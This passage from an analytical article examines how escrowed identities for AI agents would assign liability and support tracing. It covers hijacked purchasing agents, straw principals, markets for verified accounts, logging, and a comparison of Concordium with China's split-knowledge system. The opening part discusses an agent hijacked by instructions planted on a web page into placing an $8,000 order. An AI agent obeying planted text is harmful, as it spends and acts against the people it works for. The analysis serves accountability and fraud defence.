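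A court therefore can't dismiss or simply accept a claim of hijacking. A dishonest company could plant the instructions on its own page and send its agent there. Suspicious text in the agent's history may also be harmless. When Google researchers searched public web pages for planted instructions, many of the results were research papers and articles about the problem. Where the codes and the resale money went is better evidence.

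The company may owe the bill even if its agent really was hijacked. The shop can argue that it received a valid order and that only the company could limit what its agent read and spent. The company can answer that it bought an ordinary product with a flaw that even the manufacturer can't fix. The shop's argument seems better for an $8,000 order, since the company could have stopped it by requiring a person to approve anything above $500. The shop's argument is weaker if it ignored warning signs, such as a new customer placing a large order at 2 a.m.

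### Sub-agents and employees

Because sub-agents can share their parent's key, a company may be held responsible for someone else's software. If the company's agent hires a contractor's agent and lets it work through the same connector, orders from the contractor's agent also carry the company's signature.

In the system He and colleagues describe, an agent with its own connector needs its own registration, which would distinguish the two. Separate registration is reasonable for a contractor but unworkable for helpers that exist for a few seconds. The parent could instead sign a short-lived permit for each helper's own key, stating the task and a spending limit. South warns that chains of delegation still lack a clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step.

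A different problem arises when an employee uses the company's agent for a private purchase. The employer usually has to honor the order if an outsider would reasonably think the employer had authorized it. It can then pursue the employee, but only if it can tell who gave the instruction, which it often can't. South reports that systems tend to log an agent's request as if the user had made it, and recommends credentials that identify the person and the agent separately.

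The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a purchasing manager uses a personal agent for company business, de-anonymizing the agent reveals the manager's name but not the company that received the goods.

### Straw principals and shell companies

When an agent is enrolled under a straw principal, the enrolment, signature and opening can all be technically sound and still identify the wrong person. Some straw principals cooperate for money, some act under threat, and some never learn that a thief enrolled in their name. A shell company can also be used as a straw principal, enrolled with a registration number instead of a passport.

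Remote-work fraud shows this happening at scale. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes two men who helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 100 American companies. The group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. The two men also set up shell companies that had bank accounts but no employees or operations. In a related case, the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* (2026) reports that one man managed as many as 871 proxy identities and ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen ones. Much of the workers' income was reported to the tax authorities under the victims' names.

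If those workers had been agents with escrowed credentials, opening the credentials would have revealed the victims' names. Investigators in the first case searched eight locations, recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, and seized 29 financial accounts. One of the two men was sentenced to nine years and the other to seven years and eight months, but eight other defendants were still at large in April 2026.

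A straw's name can still be a useful lead. A willing straw usually knows who paid, and a shell company's bank knows where the money went. But an identity theft victim knows nothing useful and may need a lawyer to answer the shop's claim.

### What a verified account costs

He and colleagues write that every real-name system has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. The classic study of such a market is *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013). With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants, ordering every two weeks from June 2012 to April 2013. The usual price was $40 per thousand, according to a summary published by the RCMP, Canada's federal police. In the months they were active, these merchants appeared to have registered 10–20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam.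 They earned between $127,000 and $459,000.

Phone checks have made fake accounts more expensive, though not by much in most countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that one fake phone verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States in the year to July 2025. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. In tests on American Facebook accounts, one big supplier's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

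Buyers can also take over an established account. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on a single marketplace, up from 3,112 in an earlier study covering 2019–2021. Sellers asked $366.7 million in total, but the sales with disclosed prices came to $1.16 million. Most of this trade is in the open. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found more than 38,000 listings on public marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums.

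Social media accounts rarely require a passport check, so these prices are a poor guide to what a straw principal would cost. Evidence on stronger checks is thinner. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026), a press release from a company that sells fraud detection, lists bank accounts ready to pass identity checks among the goods for sale. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relayed a report of iris scans on sale for less than $30, with no confirmation that the scans were genuine. Worldcoin, which uses such scans to establish that a user is a unique person, denied having a problem with traded scans but had detected several hundred cases in which users' credentials went to someone else's app. The project, now called World, has offered its proof of personhood to AI agents since March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World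 shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*.

A price of $30 would ruin a spammer who needs a million accounts. It would hardly trouble a thief who expects to steal $8,000.

### Repeated checks and limits on agents

China's system checks a person's face only once, so a straw hired for $30 could link a hundred agents to their own identity, at 30 cents per agent. A limit of five agents per person would raise that to $6.

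*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of sharing. Using phone-verification prices from 2013–2014, it models an attacker who needs 60 accounts and puts five on each SIM card, while an honest user buys one verification code. Raising the price of a code by a cent costs the honest user a cent and the attacker nothing. Limiting each phone number to three accounts raises the attacker's bill from $5.38 to $8.74 without changing the price of a single account.

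They don't model the burden on honest people who need several accounts, and for agents that burden could be large. A company with fifty legitimate agents would need an exemption, and a shell company could apply for the same one. To count agents, the issuer would also have to know which ones share a principal, and that profile would be a target for theft. A limit on agents per principal wouldn't have stopped the license thief, who needed only one.

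Repeating the identity check before a first large order on credit would do more against that thief. It would stop a thief who had bought a finished credential and couldn't produce the person behind it, but would do little against one who kept a straw on a monthly retainer.

Repeated checks would take up honest users' time and wrongly reject some of them. If a face check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users at random, about 10% of them will fail at least once in ten checks. In practice the failures aren't random. He et al. point to documented demographic differences in face recognition accuracy, so the same people may fail repeatedly and lose access to every service that requires the credential. They would need an alternative, such as an appointment with a human official, which a thief could also try to use.

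### Logs that can clear an honest principal

A company that never placed an order has to prove that it didn't. Its own log is weak proof, because the company could have deleted the entry. If the chip that holds the key also numbers every signature, a missing number reveals a deletion. The company can also send a daily fingerprint of the log to an outside body, which can later confirm that nobody has altered the log.

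| Log | What it can help to show | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered signatures, with a fingerprint of each message | The company's chip never signed this order | Low |
| Key changes, theft reports and cancellations | A thief could have used the key, and when the company raised the alarm | Low |
| Permits for sub-agents, with each one's model and version | Which sub-agent acted | Moderate, because it may reveal suppliers |
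| Who gave each instruction and approved each payment | An employee exceeded their authority | High for staff, whose working day it records |
| Everything the agent read before it acted | Planted instructions caused the order | Highest, because it copies other people's emails and files |

South recommends logging authentication, authorization decisions and agent actions. Those records would help with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but showing that an agent was hijacked also requires the text it read. Dziemian and colleagues consider agents' tool histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so a log of that text is more likely to help an expert after a dispute than to warn the company in time.

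The company can limit the intrusion by keeping the full reading history only for sessions in which the agent spent money. It can encrypt that history and delete it after the deadline for a claim. The same kind of history would be the best defense against a false accusation for the journalist whose agent collects documents about a ministry, but the police could seize it and read it as a list of sources. The journalist may reasonably decide to keep nothing and accept a weaker defense.

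## Two systems built for agents: Concordium and China's national identity layer

Two systems designed for AI agents put many of these choices into practice in 2026. Concordium is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. The other is the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe. The organizations behind both systems promise that shops won't learn the trading company's name but that an authority can. These organizations also wrote most of the available descriptions, so their promises are worth checking against the technical details.

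### Enrolling on Concordium

Opening a Concordium account requires an identity check. According to Concordium's process document of October 2025, a person scans a passport or similar ID for an *identity provider*, an outside company such as Notabene or Digital Trust Solutions. Businesses submit corporate papers, which a provider called Global Finreg handles. Each provider keeps its customers' identity records and gives them credentials for opening accounts. Each account carries an encrypted number, the *public holder identifier*, which leads back to the provider's record. The provider doesn't know which accounts its customers open.

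In late May 2026, Concordium launched a registry for agents. An owner registers an agent by creating a unique digital token that belongs to the owner's account. One account can hold up to 2,000 agents, according to Concordium's *The Agent Registry, Explained*. An agent that works on another blockchain can also join. Concordium's *Agent Registry* describes a second registry, which records proof that the agent's key on that blockchain belongs to a Concordium account.

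Concordium's draft specification, *CIS-8004* (2026), lets anyone look up which account owns an agent. A shop therefore sees a lasting pseudonym for the owner, whose name is held in escrow. If the trading company keeps fifty agents under one account, its competitors can tell that all fifty have the same owner. The company can avoid this by opening several accounts with the same credential.

Owners can also sell or give away an agent, and the agent keeps its number. A court that looked up the license thief's agent today might find an innocent buyer. The court would need the ledger's history to find out which account owned the agent on the night of the order.

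### Three investigations

Concordium's 2026 article *When the System Is Asked to Open* describes how investigators would start from an account, a person or an agent. Concordium calls the key holders *privacy guardians*. The *Authority*, the body that obtains the court order, carries every message between the guardians and the identity provider.

Suppose investigators have a suspicious account and want a name:

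1. The Authority obtains a court order and copies the account's encrypted identifier from the ledger.
2. It presents both to the guardians. Each guardian applies its share of the key and returns a partial result.
3. Once two of the three guardians have answered, the Authority combines their results into the full identifier.
4. The Authority sends the identifier to the identity provider, which finds the matching record and returns the name.

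The guardians never see the name and the provider never needs the account's address, but both go to the Authority, which can then connect the name to everything the account has ever done on the ledger. Each disclosure therefore covers the whole account, even when the court is interested in only one payment.

Concordium's example is the April 2026 theft of $285 million in about 12 minutes from Drift Protocol, a service on another blockchain. The company blames the lack of verified identities, but that explanation seems too simple. By Concordium's own account, the attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who approved transactions. A group that patient could probably also find a straw principal, as the North Korean remote workers did.

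Investigators can also start with a name and look for accounts. The company gives the example of a money-laundering case in which American investigators knew the suspects but took months to find 21 wallet addresses. On Concordium, the Authority would send the person's details to every identity provider. A provider with a match would return the record with an encrypted *linking key*. Two guardians would help decrypt the key, and the Authority would get a list of all the person's accounts.

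This would help against a launderer, but it is the more dangerous power for a journalist whose name the ministry already knows. The ministry would learn which accounts the journalist uses and could then find the journalist's agents in the public registry. Every provider, even those that never had the journalist as a customer, would also learn that somebody is looking for the journalist. Concordium's *Identity disclosure processes* requires court orders in both directions but sets no higher standard for this one.

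When an investigation starts with an agent, investigators use the registry to find an account and then follow the same steps as in the first. They may find two accounts, because the registry lists both an owner and a payment account, and the owner can name somebody else's account for payments if that person signs to show control of it. Investigators may then have two names and still have to work out who was in charge of the agent.

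### Spending limits missing from the specification

The company also claims that its protocol enforces each agent's spending limits, permitted assets and jurisdiction the same way it keeps a payment from exceeding an account's balance. If so, investigators could infer that any completed transaction was within the agent's permissions.

The registry's specification doesn't support this claim. It has fields for an agent's number, owner, description file, outside key, payment account, status, dates and free-form notes. Owners can register, update, transfer and revoke agents. No function sets a spending limit or checks a payment against one, and Concordium's reference page, *CIS-8004*, lists none either. An owner could write "maximum $500" in the notes, but the registry wouldn't enforce it. Another part of the protocol might enforce a limit, and Concordium acknowledges that some layers of its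 agent system are still in development. A court should ask to see the mechanism before relying on it.

Even a working spending limit would not have stopped the license fraud, because the agent ordered on credit and there was no payment for the blockchain to block. A limit also can't show that the owner wanted a transaction, since an attacker who hijacks an agent can spend up to the limit.

### Which court, and whose order

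The company's article says that only a Swiss court order can start a disclosure and that a "regulatory demand" cannot. But Concordium's guide to its identity system calls for one order from the guardian's jurisdiction and a second from the identity provider's. The process document requires the second order only if the provider is in a different jurisdiction. So the order is Swiss only because the guardians are in Switzerland, and guardians elsewhere would answer to other courts.

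Concordium's page on accounts is even looser. It lets a police force or a financial regulator begin the process and accepts a warrant, a court order "or similar instrument." That phrase could cover a document no judge has signed, though a Swiss law firm would presumably check what Swiss law requires before acting on it. The page also limits disclosure to governmental bodies, so the shop couldn't receive the name directly, but a court hearing its claim might qualify.

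Concordium stresses that Switzerland belongs to none of the well-known intelligence-sharing alliances. This offers less protection than it might seem to, because Swiss authorities cooperate with foreign criminal investigations, as they did in the Benedik case.

### The guardians' ties to the Foundation

Concordium's *Identity Without Surveillance by Design* describes the guardians as "independent law firms." An overview from Concordium names only two, memo.law and MLL. Both are Swiss. The Concordium Foundation, the Swiss non-profit behind the blockchain, approved them and pays their costs. The overview is undated, so the guardians may have changed since.

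Both firms have had other ties to the Foundation. Blockworks' *Token Transparency Concordium* (2026), a disclosure the project filed in August, lists an attorney at Memo.Law as a board member of both the Foundation and its operating company. *Міжн. реєстрація № 1743723* (2022), a Ukrainian copy of an international trademark record, lists MLL as the Foundation's representative.

If the two firms are still guardians, together they hold enough shares to decrypt any identifier sealed under their keys. Both have had business with the same foundation in the same country, though nothing here suggests that either has done anything wrong. Appointing new guardians would not automatically change who can decrypt existing users' identifiers, because the system sets the guardians and the threshold when it issues an identity.

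The Foundation has a financial interest in the system's reputation. At the end of May 2026, it held about 28% of all Concordium tokens, directly or through its companies, and it receives 10% of transaction fees. Its board also makes the final decision on changes to the protocol.

The identity provider is the more convincing safeguard. Two dishonest guardians could copy an encrypted identifier from the public ledger and decrypt it without anyone noticing, but they would get only a number, and they would still need the provider to match it to a name. Suppose the provider has the same 5% chance of being compromised and 10% chance of being unavailable as each key holder in the earlier example. Requiring its help lowers the chance that enough parties are compromised to name somebody from 0.73% to about 0.04%, but raises the chance that a lawful opening fails from 2.8% to 12.5%.

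That calculation assumes independent failures, so it doesn't cover a government with power over both guardians and the provider. The encrypted identifiers also stay on the ledger permanently, whereas a shop can delete its old sealed records.

Concordium's published process includes no public log of openings and no notice to the account holder. The company does not appear to have reported any completed disclosure, for a person or an agent. It may never have carried one out, but its process would not make one public if it had.

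### How China's system links an agent to a person

The Chinese system depends on a number called the *pairwise reference*. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, operates a national service that verifies people's identities for websites and apps. In the service's anonymous mode, a website receives only this number and confirmation that the person is real. The website gets the same number whenever that person returns, but every other website gets a different number for them. Two websites therefore can't find shared customers by comparing numbers.

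The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, uses this mode to enroll people who own agents. Suppose Wang runs a small trading business by herself:

1. She opens SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's app for a face check.
2. The ministry tells SIC that she is real and supplies her reference, say 4471. SIC creates an identifier for her without learning her name.
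3. She installs SIC's connector, a piece of software that links her agent to the system, on her own computer. Her agent creates its keys there, and she registers the public one with SIC.
4. SIC issues a credential that ties the agent's key to her identifier. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the country's internet registry, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

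For her next agent, Wang skips the face check and only registers the new key. When an agent calls a service that requires a credential, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it. The service keeps the proof as evidence.

| Holder | What its records contain | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Wang's name and the number 4471 | Her agents |
| SIC | The number 4471, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
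| CNNIC | Each agent's address, location on the network and public key | The number 4471 and her name |
| A shop | One agent's address and a record of its calls | The number 4471, her name and the list of her other agents |

Because the number 4471 is specific to SIC, the ministry can presumably tell that Wang enrolled, though not which agents she runs.

Only law and office procedure keep the ministry's records separate from SIC's. Each body holds a set of records rather than a share of a cryptographic key, so anyone with both sets could match them in seconds.

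He and colleagues explain that they took the split from the ministry's existing national service, and that a cryptographic threshold would have required rebuilding it. That is a reasonable engineering justification, but it means Wang's name stays hidden from SIC only while SIC uses the anonymous mode. The ministry can also return full names to government agencies with legal authorization.

### The two-step trace

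To find out who owns an agent, a legal authority first orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference, 4471. It then orders the ministry to supply the name that matches that number. As on Concordium, only the authority learns that the agent belongs to Wang, because SIC never sees the name and the ministry never finds out which agent prompted the request.

The two steps may be less separate than they look. He et al. count law enforcement among the authorities that may trace an agent, and China's police answer to the ministry that holds the names. When the police investigate, SIC may be the only agency outside their chain of command that has to cooperate.

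He and colleagues describe only how to trace an agent to a person, but the same records would also allow the reverse. An authority that started with Wang's name could get her number from the ministry and then a list of all her agents from SIC, much as in Concordium's second kind of investigation.

### The limits its designers concede

He et al. call the state's power to compel both agencies the design's main limitation. No technical control would block an improper order, and if the law allowed it, the state could match the two sets of records in bulk.

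SIC can log which agent's reference it disclosed, and the ministry can log which reference it matched to a name. But nobody can currently combine the two logs into a full account of a trace, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the link. He et al. want an independent body to have the power to compare them. A simpler check would compare only the totals. If SIC disclosed 40 references in a year and the ministry resolved 43 that belong to SIC, someone should have to explain the extra three.

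The system can't notify Wang of a trace, because neither agency knows that the authority has identified a particular agent's owner.

A separate reference for each agent would stop SIC from grouping all of Wang's agents into one profile. He et al. didn't adopt that design, noting that it would complicate canceling credentials and tracing several agents at once.

The power to block Wang may matter more to her than the power to trace her. When an authorized government agency makes a formal request, SIC can block her reference, and services that check credentials will then reject her agents' calls. SIC could technically do this on its own, but its procedures forbid it. He et al. have not settled which agencies may ask, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, how she could appeal, or whether anyone will publish statistics. An agency could shut down a business this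 way without learning whose it was, so safeguards that apply only to tracing would not help.

He and colleagues also describe the harshest reading of their own design, as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface." They answer that enrolment is voluntary, businesses hold no names, and neither agency alone can identify anyone. Beyond that, they rely on the condition about courts in their proportionality test. But they can't rule out a future law that makes enrolment compulsory.

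### Who runs it, and whether it has launched

The lead author, Yifan He, is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for SIC, CNNIC and the state service that verifies organizations. They disclose all this and advise readers to weigh the source accordingly. Red Date's stake also complicates their claim that two government agencies hold the two halves of the records. The joint venture that runs SIC's half is mostly owned by SIC but also has a private shareholder.

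In July 2026, the system was in internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter. It is unclear whether it launched. He and his colleagues have promised to report how much misuse they see and how often authorities trace an agent, though government secrecy rules may require them to give some figures as ranges or omit them. They also promised not to treat zero traces as proof of success, because it could equally mean that few people use the system. Outsiders can't inspect the system, so even after a launch they would depend on the operators for most of the evidence.

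### Two other Chinese registries

Two other Chinese projects did go into use in 2026, and it is easy to mistake either for this launch.

China's GB/Z 185-2026 is a set of national standards for connecting agents from different makers. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that the country's market regulator unveiled it on June 26. Its seven parts give guidance on matters such as identity codes, how agents find one another and how they use tools. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that organizers gave out the first identity codes, more than 2,000, to agents in important industries at a ceremony in July. State media call the codes traceable digital identity cards.

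The other is a network from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. It registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find one another. It began trials in Beijing, and Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that a second center opened in Xiamen on September 18, with six applications connected. By October 9, companies, universities and developers could apply to join the network, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

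A CAICT official in Xiamen said the network should establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. He and colleagues ask some of the same questions. But the reports on the two projects mention no sealed identity, no division of records between agencies and no procedure for unmasking, so the projects' numbers are not evidence that anyone uses the split-knowledge system.

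### The two systems compared

| Question | Concordium | China's split-knowledge system |
|---|---|---|
| Who enrolls? | Every account holder, through an outside identity provider | People through the police ministry, and organizations through a state registry |
| Who holds what? | The provider has names, the guardians have key shares, and the ledger has encrypted identifiers | The ministry has names, and SIC has agents |
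| What opens the record? | Court orders, two of three guardians and the provider | Legal orders to both agencies |
| What keeps the halves apart? | Encryption and separate organizations | Law and procedure |
| Who watches? | The published process has no public log and no notice | Each agency can log its own step, and the system sends no notice |
| Who can defeat it? | Two guardians working with the provider, a government that can compel all three, or a thief with a straw principal | A government that compels both agencies, colluding officials, or a thief with a straw principal |
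| What can outsiders link? | All the agents and transactions of one account | One agent's calls to different services |
| Who can cut an agent off? | Its owner | SIC, at the request of an authorized agency |
| What evidence of use exists? | A working registry, but no published disclosure | Internal testing, with the launch unconfirmed |

### The license fraud in each system

Suppose the trading company's agent was registered on Concordium and signed the $8,000 order with a key linked to the company's account.

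1. The shop looks up the agent and finds the account that owned it that night. This takes no court order.
2. The shop takes its evidence to the police or a court, which becomes the Authority.
3. The Authority gets a Swiss order for the guardians, and another order if the identity provider is in a different country.
4. Two guardians return their partial results, and the Authority reconstructs the company's identifier.
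5. The provider matches the identifier to the company's registration papers.

In the Chinese system, the same fraud would take a different route:

1. The shop has kept the proof from the call that placed the order, which shows the agent's address. If the agent didn't also sign the order, the shop needs its own records to prove the amount.
2. The shop reports the fraud and has to persuade a legal authority to start a trace.
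3. The authority orders SIC to give up the reference for that agent.
4. The authority takes the reference to the state registry of organizations, which plays the ministry's role for companies, and gets the company's name.
5. The company finds out when the authority tells it, or when the shop's claim arrives.

The systems differ more if the thief takes $80 from each of a hundred shops. A thief who uses one agent leaves the same label at every shop in either system, so the shops can add up their losses before anyone opens a record. A more careful thief would use a hundred agents. On Concordium, the shops could still see that one account owned all the agents, unless the thief had spread them over several accounts. In the Chinese system, the agents would look unrelated to the shops and only SIC could tell that they shared a reference, so somebody would have to persuade an authority to investigate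 an $80 loss before anyone discovered that it was part of an $8,000 theft.
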